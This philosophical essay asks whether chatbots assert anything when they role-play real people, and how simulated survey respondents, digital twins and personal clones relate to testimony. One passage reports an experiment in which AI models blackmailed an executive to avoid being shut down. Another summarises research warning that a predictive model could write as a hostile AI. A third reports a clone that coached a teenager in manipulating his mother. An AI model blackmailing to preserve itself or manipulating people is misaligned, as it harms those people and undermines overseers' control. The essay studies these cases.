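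Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tiehen holds that language models are in that position about everything. They learn which words go together, but they cannot learn what causes what from this alone. Understanding beliefs and desires means knowing what causes them and what they cause. Tiehen concludes that a model has no concept of a belief, so it cannot intend to produce one in a reader and therefore cannot assert anything.

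Models do well on tests about other minds, which seems to refute this. GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions with six layers, of the form "I know that you believe that I want…", while people correctly answered 82%. Tiehen replies that the words for mental states, unlike the states themselves, are observable, so a model can learn how "pain" and "crying" occur together in text without inferring a hidden cause. He adds that a system that really understood other minds would constantly use that understanding to get what it wanted, by pleading, lying and threatening. He saw very little of this in models, and he concedes that regular lying or threats of blackmail would be much better evidence against him than any test score.

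Tiehen's article appeared in 2026, but its examples of such behaviour are from 2023 and 2024. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment called *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models managed a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had built the scenario to leave the models few other options, and a simulator can write a blackmailer as easily as a virtuous character. Even so, the threats targeted a particular person's fears and served a clear goal, which is what Tiehen had found missing when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a philosopher in 2023.

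Tiehen's premise about causes has also become less secure. Pearl's argument concerns systems that only observe, but developers now also train models by letting them act. A model might write a program, run it and check whether it works, which gives the model evidence about what its own interventions cause. Tiehen also acknowledges that his conclusion depends on defining speech acts by intentions about other people's minds. Anyone who prefers Marsili's definition, which is about commitments, can accept everything Tiehen says about causes without accepting his conclusion.

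*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore to test whether models can tell an assertion from other uses of the same words. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but it is absurd to assert, because a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

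The researchers gave 12 models sentences of this kind and asked whether what the speaker said made sense. When the speaker was reading aloud, the share of "yes" answers rose by an average of 53 percentage points if the models reasoned first, and by 40 if they did not. For ordinary sentences, it rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively, so most models were responding to the reading aloud and not just to the classroom setting. But the models did not seem to reach these answers by thinking about the speaker. Their judgements about what a speaker must believe did not match what they chose to say in her position. In some models, more than 89% of the written reasoning named Moore, which suggests they were applying a rule they had read about.

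A person can also learn a rule of conversation from a book and then follow it. The finding is a bigger problem for theories like Grice's, which require the speaker to actually consider what is in the hearer's mind.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that chatbots lack a kind of respect. In a cooperative conversation, each speaker takes the other's aim into account and tries to get things right for them. Anyone who receives this respect owes it back. If I ask a stranger whether he needs help and then walk off as he begins to answer, I have wronged him, but I owe a chatbot no apology if I close the tab while it is mid-sentence. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no such respect for me, since otherwise I would owe it some in return. Because he reserves "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge when they cooperate, he also concludes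 that chatbots cannot assert. He allows that we may still learn from them, as we do from a reliable clock.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what I owe the chatbot to what it does for me. Almotahari suggests that we owe it nothing because brushing it off cannot hurt it. In that case, it might take my aim into account as carefully as any librarian, and I would still not owe it politeness. He would answer that an attitude is not the respect he means unless it creates a claim to the same treatment in return. That keeps the argument valid, but the conclusion then depends on whether a chatbot can be harmed, and we learn little about how it chooses its words.

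### Chatbots as props

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless and asks how we can learn anything from them. He answers that we play a game of make-believe in which the text on the screen is a prop. An actor playing Brutus can use a banana as the dagger, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. In the same way, we can treat text as a character's answer even if nobody meant anything by it.

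Mallory uses this to reinterpret a story about ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was disturbed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He thought the program had induced a delusion. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was playing along, like a theatregoer who cries at a death on stage, and did not want a colleague to see her typing about private matters.

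Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine a boot, but also tells us where to find Crotone on a map. Mallory thinks that we use pocket calculators in this way too, pretending to ask a question and receive an answer. The answer deserves trust because of how the calculator works. We can play the same game with a Ouija board, but its answers have no reliable connection with the facts.

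Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, since it treats chatbots only as more convincing props. They think chatbots are also closer to human speakers in substance, and the newer experiments on planning support them. But Mallory's account covers our case fairly easily. On his view, the request to answer as Harrow replaces one fictional speaker, the chatbot, with another. On Williams and Bayne's view, the request changes more, because the chatbot could have made at least a proto-assertion about rents and is now pretending to be somebody else.

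### What the instruction to play a role changes

The standard account of pretended assertion comes from John Searle's 1975 article "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse". Searle compared a newspaper report with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a young officer looks forward to ten days without horses. Nothing in the grammar distinguishes the two. But a reporter who asserts something commits herself to its truth, must be able to give evidence for it, and must believe it. Murdoch took on none of these obligations in writing about her officer. According to Searle, she pretended to assert, under a convention that suspends the usual rules, without intending to deceive anyone. When Arthur Conan Doyle wrote the Sherlock Holmes stories, he went further and pretended to be Dr Watson making assertions.

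Searle noted that nobody can pretend without intending to. If a chatbot has no intentions, it can't pretend to be Harrow, and the pretence has to be the user's. Mallory's version allows for this, since a reader can play the game alone. Searle also held that a work of fiction may contain serious assertions, and his example was the remark about happy and unhappy families that opens *Anna Karenina*. The claim about rent freezes could also be a serious assertion, since the user wanted to know about housing and may take only the "I" as make-believe.

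*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It requires Claude to be more honest than many people expect of each other and rules out even white lies. These norms apply only to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, and not to "performative" assertions, which "both speakers know" do not directly express the speaker's own views. (Austin used "performative" differently, for utterances such as promises.) If a user asks Claude to play a role and it says false things as that character, it has not been dishonest. Persuasive essays and lists of counterarguments are exempt for the same reason.

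A sentence that is not a lie may still be one Claude shouldn't write, because a separate part of the document deals with harm. Businesses that build on Claude may give it another name and personality, but they may not have it claim to be human when a user sincerely asks, or give users false information that could deceive them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reaches a similar result by ranking its rules according to who may change them. Users can relax the rule against lying for themselves, which allows role-play they have requested. OpenAI also commits not to let customisation override anything above the level it calls "guideline". It encourages developers who build on its models to do the same but does not require it.

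Anthropic assumes in its rules that Claude can make sincere assertions, which Butlin and Viebahn deny. A developer can require a model to behave as a sincere speaker would, but that does not make it one. The rules' condition about what both speakers know is more useful. The user who typed Harrow's name knows that she is not answering, but anyone who sees the reply later may not.

That leaves three ways to read "Rent freezes reduce the supply of rental housing, as I have argued for years", and they differ in what would make the sentence wrong:

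- **Pretence.** The sentence belongs to a character. It can be out of character, as it would be if Harrow never wrote about policy, but it is not a false statement by anyone.
- **A report of what Harrow would say.** This is wrong if Harrow thinks otherwise, even if rent freezes do reduce supply. How often such reports are right is a matter for experiments that compare simulations with the people themselves.
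- **A false attribution.** Someone presents the sentence as Harrow's own words. This is wrong even if she agrees with every word, because she didn't say it.

The wording is the same in each case, so only the context can show which reading is right. A chatbot's reply can often be read in more than one way. Many users who ask for Harrow presumably hope that the character will also accurately represent what Harrow herself thinks, and that her views will be a good guide to housing.

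### Whether an expert's name makes the answer better

People who write prompts have long believed that telling a model it is an expert improves its answers. *Playing Pretend* (2025), a report from the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, tested this on six models with difficult multiple-choice questions in science, engineering and law. Some came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. The researchers told a model, for example, that it was a physics expert before giving it physics problems. This made no significant difference to accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling a model it was an expert in an unrelated field also changed little, and sometimes made the answers worse. When the researchers told models to be a layperson, a young child or a toddler, accuracy generally fell.

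An earlier, broader test had the same result. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024) compared 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions, using models from four families, and found that adding a role did not improve accuracy. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight would have helped, but the researchers' methods for predicting that role often did no better than picking one at random.

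An older study, *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), found large gains when ChatGPT played a suitable role. Its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on a set of algebra problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words. The researchers thought the role had prompted the model to work step by step. Many newer models do that without a role, which may be why the later tests found so little benefit.

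These experiments used types of people, such as "a physics expert", and questions with agreed answers, rather than named economists and disputed policies. A role can evidently make a model withhold what it knows, as the toddler role did, and an accurate imitation of Harrow would repeat Harrow's mistakes. On rents, a user can seek a "yes" by naming an economist known to oppose rent control, or a "no" by naming a supporter. The choice of name may then determine the answer before the model considers any evidence. In Goffman's terms, the prompter becomes more of an author than the short instruction suggests.

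A much more ambitious use of simulated experts appears in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues. They wanted a safe way to get advanced models to help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They reasoned that if a language model is basically a predictor of text, one could give it the opening of a paper by a capable and well-meaning human researcher and let it predict the rest. The result should resemble human work, and the model would not need goals of its own to produce it.

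Hubinger and colleagues worried a good deal about their own proposal. An accurate predictor writes what the researcher would probably have written, so its output should be no better than the researcher's own work. If the prompt asks for something no person could write, such as a complete solution to the alignment problem, the most likely author may be a future AI system. The model would then predict what that system would write, and the system might be hostile. Readers might not notice the change of author, because the researcher's name would still be at the top of the page. Hubinger and colleagues suggested asking for more modest work and describing circumstances in which a human author is much more likely than a machine. They also worried about self-fulfilling predictions.

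They nonetheless thought this was the safest known way to get work at or slightly above the human level from such models. The plan depends on the model remaining a predictor after further training, and they did not assume that it would. The coin-toss experiment suggests they were right to be careful. If the Assistant's preferences can affect what a model writes as the user, they may also affect what it writes as an alignment researcher, or as Harrow.

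### One sentence in three uses

If the user reads the reply and closes the window, neither Harrow nor the user has asserted anything. Harrow didn't write the sentence or authorise anyone to speak for her, as she would have by licensing a digital clone, and the user only made a request. On Searle's account, the "I" is a pretence, either by the chatbot or only by the user. The claim about housing is the best candidate for an assertion, and it belongs at most to the chatbot, as a proto-assertion if Williams and Bayne are right.

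The user may take the housing claim about as seriously as the chatbot's ordinary answer, but Harrow's name is no reason to take it more seriously. "As I have argued for years" is a reason to look up what she has published. The economics is also easy to check elsewhere. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian found that when San Francisco extended rent control to more buildings in 1994, the affected landlords cut the supply of rental housing by 15%. Their study covers one city and a different policy from a freeze, and a flat "yes" leaves out both the finding and its limits.

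Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, argues that a chatbot's flat verdict on a high-stakes matter needs grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. His example is a citizen who asks whether a cabinet secretary was seriously corrupt. Rents are a less delicate subject, but the role-play has a similar defect because it offers a famous person's authority where the reader needs evidence. The operator is responsible for the reliability of its service. But the user chose the name, and so has less to complain about than someone using a product that already has experts' names attached, as Grammarly's did.

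If the user forwards the reply to a friend with the label "I asked a chatbot to answer as Judith Harrow," the user makes a true assertion about how the text came about. The label also gives the friend the knowledge that Anthropic's definition requires both speakers to have, so the reply is still a pretence when the friend reads it.

The user has not asserted that rent freezes reduce supply, because quoting a sentence doesn't commit anyone to it. Adding "She's right about this" would endorse the claim about housing and imply that Harrow holds it. A label such as "Here's what Judith Harrow thinks about rent freezes" would assert something about her, and the user would need better grounds for that than the chatbot's reply. Even with the careful label, the friend may fairly ask why the user sent the quotation. As with the man at the staff dinner, a person can be to blame for what a remark suggests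 without having asserted it. If the friend passes on a screenshot without the label, the friend is responsible for the omission.

**The user posts the sentence online as a quotation from Judith Harrow.** The user asserts that Harrow said it, knowing she didn't. That is a lie about Harrow, whether or not the claim about rents is true. By presenting her as an authority, the user probably also asserts, or at least strongly suggests, that rent freezes reduce supply.

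Readers learn that someone claims Harrow said this, and they should not count it as evidence of her views until they find a source. If they believe it and challenge her, the sanctions that Butlin and Viebahn describe will fall on the wrong person. Harrow, who cares about her credibility, may lose some of it over a sentence she never wrote. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an online essay, argues that people who publicly assert something should stake some of their own reputation on it, but the poster has staked Harrow's.

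The chatbot did not lie to the poster, who had asked for role-play, and it made no statement to the readers. The operator may share some blame if its service made such quotations easy to produce and hard to recognise. But the poster must retract the post and answer for the harm. Someone who reposts it in good faith also makes a false assertion and ought to correct it, but can refer anyone who challenges it to the poster. Harrow can deny the quotation without saying what she thinks about rent freezes. If she replied "I never said that, but I agree", she would be asserting the claim about housing herself for the first time.

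## Simulations tested against the person's own answers

When a chatbot answers as the economist Judith Harrow, readers can take its answer as a report of what the real Harrow would say. Researchers can test such reports by asking the model and the person the same question. If their answers nearly always agreed, it might seem pedantic to insist that only one of them could speak for Harrow.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

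Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, ran an early test with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was then still alive. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on his works, asked him and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without picking the best ones. Then 425 people tried to find Dennett's answer among the five. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time.

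The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts picked one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog did about as well, at 48%. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, another 98 people from an online research platform took a shorter quiz and averaged 1.2 correct answers out of five, hardly better than guessing.

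The experts picked Dennett's own answer 51% of the time. Their wrong choices were spread over four machine answers, each of which drew only about 12% of their votes on average, so the model was less convincing than the 51% suggests. But GPT-3 is a very old model by now, and it still fooled people who had read Dennett for years. Dennett called it "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and warned that it could do great damage.

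The quiz measured whether the answers sounded like Dennett, not whether he agreed with them. An answer could have his tone and favourite examples while defending a view he rejected. Questions with a fixed set of options make it easier to check whether a model gives the same answers as a person.

### Agents built from interviews

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested simulations of 1,052 Americans against those people's own answers. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, first about their life story and then about subjects such as race and policing. The researchers made an agent of each participant by putting the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and telling the model to imitate that person. The agent and the participant then answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey,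 a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later, the participants answered them all again.

The second round was there because people are not consistent. If a woman gives the same answer both times to only 80 questions out of 100, it seems harsh to expect an agent to match her on all 100. Park and colleagues therefore divided the agent's match rate by the participant's own:

normalised accuracy = (share of answers the agent matched) ÷ (share of answers the participant repeated two weeks later)

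If the agent matched this woman on 68 questions, its normalised accuracy would be 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85. The study's average was also 0.85, since the agents matched 68.85% of the participants' answers and the participants repeated 81.25% of their own.

The agents chose a different answer from the participant on nearly a third of the questions, so the "85% accurate" that people often quote is not a rate of agreement, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out. Random guessing would have matched 27% of the answers, which comes to 0.33 after the same division. Agents that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview added 14 points.

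In a 2026 revision of the study, Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to questions in the interview. Agents given only the interview matched 69.4% of the participants' survey answers. Adding their answers to other survey questions raised this by about three points.

The revision also tested whether an agent resembled its own participant or just the typical person the model simulates by default. For 200 participants, it compared the best-informed agents with both the participants and a blank simulation that had no information about anyone. These agents agreed with the participant 73% of the time and with the blank simulation 64% of the time, while the participants agreed with themselves 80% of the time. Agents that had only demographic facts agreed with the participant 61% of the time and with the blank simulation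 75% of the time. So the interviews and surveys made the agents more like particular people.

This was only true of what people said about themselves. The participants also played games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. None of the agents predicted their choices more closely than guessing the average choice every time. The agents favoured whatever earned the most money more than the participants did.

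### Digital twins and generic answers

Marketing researchers call a model of one particular person a digital twin. Olivier Toubia of Columbia University and colleagues created Twin-2K-500, the best-known public dataset for making them. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), it holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. In a first test, twins made from these answers did about as well as Park's agents. Their accuracy was 72%, which is 88% of the rate at which participants matched their own answers when asked again.

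Toubia then joined a much harder test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain news article or apply for a certain job. Each twin had its person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers measured the gap between the twin's answer and the person's as a share of the scale's range, then subtracted it from 1 to get the twin's score. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the gap was one step out of six and the twin scored 0.833.

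They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each outcome. This shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no such relationship.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
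| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person. When a few of a twin's answers seem accurate, that may therefore reflect the model's knowledge of people in general. The correlation of about 0.2 is better evidence that the twins captured something individual, though not much. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

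Park and colleagues had reported far higher correlations, but they calculated them differently. For each participant, they correlated the agent's answers with the person's across questions. An agent can do well on this measure by predicting what nearly everyone prefers. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, so a twin got no credit for predicting that most people dislike hidden fees.

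The errors also followed patterns. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Their answers expressed more trust in other people and less objection to hiring algorithms than the people's own answers did. They also tended to answer every factual question correctly, even though each twin was based on 500 answers from a person with ordinary gaps in their knowledge.

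Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that twins tested at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, also estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors about Republicans and Black adults. Smith's companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. This fits Peng's finding that the twins varied too little. If a model relies on stereotypes, it will make the members of each group too similar and exaggerate the differences between groups.

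It isn't clear why Park's newer agents were closer to their own participants than to a generic person while Peng's twins were not. A better model may have helped, although Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results overall. The questions also differed. The General Social Survey is decades old and many of its questions concern lasting attitudes, while Peng and colleagues deliberately included new material that could not have been in any model's training data. Other work suggests that how a model uses the data matters. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full list of a person's answers with a learned summary of which answers are relevant to which questions, and a small model's exact matches on Twin-2K-500 rose from 57% to 62%.

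But even good average scores may be weak evidence that a model can simulate individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) had models estimate people's personality scores from their writing, and found that many models had low average error because they stayed close to what people usually score. Such estimates are roughly right for most people but wrong for unusual people, for whom a personal simulation would be most useful.

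### Informants and sources of information

Suppose one of these agents has matched its participant, Ellen, on every question so far. The agent is now asked a question that nobody has put to Ellen, and it answers, "I favour the death penalty for murder." Has Ellen told us what she thinks?

The philosopher Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), distinguished informants from mere sources of information. An informant tells you something, while a source of information is anything you can work something out from, such as the rings that show a tree's age. A person can be either. A guest who says it is raining is an informant, but one who walks in soaked and says nothing is only a source of information. We treat an informant as taking part in our inquiry, whereas the soaked guest may not even know we were wondering about the weather.

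Ellen was an informant during her interview. Whether she is one when the agent answers depends partly on how the agent arrived at the answer. In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues estimate that for about one survey question in ten, the participant had already given the answer in the interview while talking about something else, and the model found it. For another four in ten, the interview provided some basis for an inference. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

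If Ellen had told the interviewer that she favours the death penalty, the agent would be passing on her testimony, though a quotation from the transcript would do that better. If she had talked only about her church and her brother's job as a policeman, and the model had inferred her view of the death penalty from that, she would be a source of information about her opinion without having told anyone what it was.

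Sanford Goldberg makes a related distinction between beliefs that rest on testimony and beliefs that rest on an instrument. If you ask a stranger the time, you rely on someone who can form beliefs carefully or carelessly, so we can assess the stranger's belief as well as yours. If you read the time from a clock, the clock may be fast, but only your reliance on it can be reasonable or unreasonable.

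Chatbots are not clearly instruments or sources of testimony. We read an instrument by interpreting a sign, such as the position of a needle, but a chatbot produces sentences that we can believe or reject. Testimony also consists of sentences, but philosophers normally assume that it comes from a human being. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, notes that Ori Freiman has therefore proposed a third category, called technology-based belief. Freiman has since written of "AI-testimony" as well.

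Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much. Most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which he assumes current systems lack. He proposes treating a system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, when this helps to answer a practical question such as when to rely on it.

Bell's proposal works well for Ellen's agent, provided we compare the agent with an acquaintance who once listened to Ellen for two hours, and not with Ellen herself. If we asked the acquaintance what Ellen would say, the answer "She would probably be in favour" would be the acquaintance's testimony about Ellen. The agent's answer is similar, but its use of "I" makes a third party's guess look like Ellen's statement of her own view.

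### Why a prediction is not someone's word

Ellen gave no assurance about the death penalty, so on the assurance view of testimony, her supposed answer is not testimony. But even without that view, the agent's answer differs from one she gave herself. Suppose she opposes the death penalty. If she had said in her interview that she supported it, she would have misled the researchers, and they could reproach her for it. Nobody can reproach her for the agent's answer, and she may not even know that anyone asked the question.

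The two cases also differ if she changes her mind. Park's participants answered almost one question in five differently after only two weeks. If Ellen tells a pollster in May that she favours the death penalty and in June that she opposes it, she has revised her answer, and the pollster may ask why. If the May answer came from the agent instead, Ellen has no earlier answer of her own to take back, whether or not the agent was right about her in May.

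Some people have no settled opinion until someone asks. Ellen might have to think about it, remember a case from the news, and make up her mind as she answers. A model might correctly predict what she will decide, but it can't make up her mind for her. This is easier to see with choices than with opinions, since she would still have to cast her own vote even if a model predicted it with near certainty.

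Normalised accuracy can rise above 1. This would happen if an agent matched Ellen's original answers more often than Ellen herself did two weeks later. The agent would then be a better guide than she is to what she said in the first round, but it would be strange to conclude that it had a better claim than Ellen to speak for her.

Pollsters have had to take a position on this because simulated respondents are much cheaper than real ones. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, says that Pew's results rest on "the views that real people report to us". Pew grants that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that part of the point of polling is to ask people. This position is stronger than the objection that simulations are not yet good enough, because more accurate simulations would not refute it.

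### If the source is reliable enough

Someone who only wants to know what Ellen thinks may consider all this irrelevant. Reliabilists in epistemology hold, roughly, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The process need not include anybody's promise. On this view, if the agent is right about Ellen as often as her own answers are, a person who believes the agent is as well justified as one who asked her. The agent might even be more accurate on subjects people lie to pollsters about.

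I concede most of this. Magnus believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, without supposing that anyone has personally told him so. An instrument can also be more trustworthy than a speaker. A breathalyser may give the police better evidence of whether a driver has been drinking than the driver's own word.

But failing a breath test is not the same as confessing to drinking. The reliabilist has shown that evidence can justify a belief as well as testimony can, but not that good enough evidence becomes testimony. If the police reported that a driver who failed the test had admitted to drinking, the report would be false however accurate the device was.

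Peng and colleagues found that twins did worse on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, apparently because they gave that answer more often than the people did. This is evidence against the hope that agents might be more candid than people.

### How often a simulated answer is right

An overall match rate can also mislead readers about a single answer. Suppose 90% of people like Ellen would answer yes to a question, and the agent matches a person's answer 70% of the time, whether that answer is yes or no. If the agent says Ellen would answer no, the chance that it is right is only about 21%, because most of the people it predicts would answer no would actually answer yes.

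Take 1,000 people like her. Of these, 900 would say yes, and the agent gets 30% of them wrong, so it reports "no" for 270 of them. The other 100 would say no, and the agent gets 70 of them right. Altogether it says "no" 340 times and is right in 70 of those cases:

(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.07 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.21

So the "no" is right only about 21% of the time, and Ellen would most likely say yes. The agent's "yes" answers are right about 95% of the time, but we learn little from them. For a "no" to be more likely right than wrong, the agent would have to match people more than 90% of the time, which is more often than Park's participants matched their own answers.

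Real agents don't make both kinds of mistake equally often. Since they tend to stay close to the typical answer, they may say "no" too rarely, which would make each "no" more likely to be right. If an agent wrongly reported "no" for just 5% of the people who would say yes, and correctly reported it for only 30% of those who would say no, its "no" would be right 40% of the time, which is better than 21% but still too low to believe the answer.

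A second calculation applies to experts like Harrow, where the user wants to know about the world and not just about her. Suppose that she is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, that the simulation matches her 70% of the time, and that its mismatches have nothing to do with her mistakes. The output is right if she is right and the simulation matches her, or if she is wrong and it fails to match her:

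(0.90 × 0.70) + (0.10 × 0.30) = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66

Harrow is right 90% of the time, but the model answering as Harrow is right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the model could do better than 66% when answering as itself, asking it to answer as Harrow would make its answers less accurate.

The assumption that the errors are independent is doubtful, because the twins in Peng's studies often had information that the people they simulated lacked. If the simulation differed from Harrow every time she was wrong and matched her 70% of the time overall, its answers would be right 80% of the time. If it copied all her mistakes, they would be right only 60% of the time. So the best case for someone who wants the truth about rents is a simulation that differs from Harrow whenever she is wrong, but the answers it corrects would be falsely attributed to her.

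### Judging an answer without a track record

Both calculations require figures that readers seldom have, so most people have to judge a simulated answer as they would anything else they read. Magnus goes through five ways we usually do this and argues that each works badly for chatbots. They work even less well when the chatbot speaks as a real person.

We may trust a claim because it comes from a reputable source. Magnus thinks that a chatbot cannot have this kind of authority, because it has no concern for whether its sentences are true. His examples come from the ChatGPT of 2023, and his view is more disputable now than it was then. But a simulated expert can mislead people without any authority of its own, because readers will give it the authority of the real expert.

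We also trust people who write like experts, because it is hard to pick up the language of physics without learning some physics. When a language model writes like an expert, its style is not good evidence of expertise. In the Dennett experiment, the model's answers sounded enough like Dennett to fool even specialists, whether or not he would have agreed with the answers.

A claim's content can count for or against it too. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is obviously wrong. But he argues that we can use this check only to reject claims. When a person asserts something plausible, we may have some reason to believe it, but a chatbot's plausible claim doesn't give us that reason, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish its guesses from its assertions. With simulated people, plausibility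 can even be a bad sign. An answer may sound like what a retired farmer would say because the model used the same stereotype we do.

Another method is to test a source on what we already know and then trust it a little further. Magnus found that ChatGPT explained a well-known argument quite well but got a closely related, obscure thesis badly wrong. Peng and colleagues found a similar problem with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment, which was probably in the model's training data, but none in a new one. A researcher who had checked the twins only against the classic experiment would have trusted them too much.

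Finally, we can consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Asking one chatbot several times, or asking several simulations of Ellen built from the same model and interview, adds little. The answers may all agree because they share a mistake.

Magnus concludes that we should not trust chatbots without a reason we can explain clearly. He is sceptical of reliability figures because companies keep changing their models and small changes in a prompt can change the answer. This is less of a problem for an agent with a fixed prompt, model and kind of question, which is what Park and colleagues tested. Their results are the kind of reason Magnus asks for, as long as the next question resembles the ones they used. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) similarly points out that most existing tests measure how well twins predict answers researchers already have,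 which does not establish that twins can replace people in a new study.

### Who answers for Ellen's simulated opinion

The agent's answer that Ellen favours the death penalty is a prediction based on what she told the interviewer. Ellen asserted what she said in the interview, but she did not assert this. If a model can assert anything, this is the model's assertion about Ellen, and an honest wording would be "Ellen would probably say that she favours the death penalty".

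A reader may count the answer as evidence about Ellen. How strong that evidence is depends on how people like her usually answer and on how well the agent has done on similar questions. It is stronger for a familiar survey question than for a new one, and very weak as a guide to what she would do with her money. If the matter is important and Ellen is alive, it would be better to ask her.

Whoever presents the prediction as a finding is responsible for it. If a company tells a client that 60% of the client's customers would accept a higher price, based only on answers from those customers' twins, the company is making its own claim about the customers. It should also give the client the error rate. Anyone who publishes the agent's sentence as a quotation from Ellen must withdraw it, as with the invented quotation attributed to Harrow.

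She agreed to the interview only for a limited purpose, and letting researchers predict her answers does not authorize the agent to speak for her. Park's participants consented to academic research, and although three members of the team have since helped to found Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, the terms of consent rule out any commercial use of the interviews.

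## Clones that people authorise to speak for them

Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who had spent a year travelling for work, built an AI copy of herself so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice while she was away. She uploaded documents about her values and the family's rules, along with screenshots of their text messages (Landymore, 2026, *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*, citing her interview with Business Insider). The clone was a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and files (Tech Times UK, 2026, *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her*). Her son asked it how to persuade his real mother to let him go to a coffee shop in Chicago, and its answer began, "Your mom very much values new experiences." He used the advice on her, and she realised afterwards that she had been "manipulated by my own reasoning".

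The economist Judith Harrow never agreed to be simulated, and Ellen agreed only to help with research. Baldeo wanted a stand-in and told her son to consult it. If a chatbot can ever make an assertion on a real person's behalf, it should be able to in a case like hers.

But the sentence her son received is about Baldeo and not in her voice. A press secretary who coached reporters on how to win concessions from the president would not be speaking for the president at that moment. If Baldeo wrote in her documents that she values new experiences, the clone passed on something she had said. The advice on how to use this against her was not hers, and she told Business Insider that she had not built the clone for that.

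In December 2023, while former Pakistani prime minister Imran Khan was in prison, his party played a four-minute speech in his voice at an online rally. According to the party's account, reported by AFP, Khan sent a script in shorthand through his lawyers, the party had it filled out in his rhetorical style, and software from ElevenLabs read the result aloud in a clone of his voice. Captions labelled the audio as an AI voice based on Khan's notes.

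In Goffman's terms, the software was the animator, whoever filled out the notes was an author along with Khan, and Khan was the principal. If he approved the finished text, he was in the position of a politician who approves a speechwriter's draft. If he only sent the notes, he authorised their substance but not necessarily every sentence of the speech. The speech opened by praising the party's social media team for attempting it, and if that praise wasn't in the notes, the team may have added it.

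Khan had decided most of what his clone would say before it spoke, whereas Baldeo had decided only what kind of person hers should sound like, and her son was the first person to see its answer.

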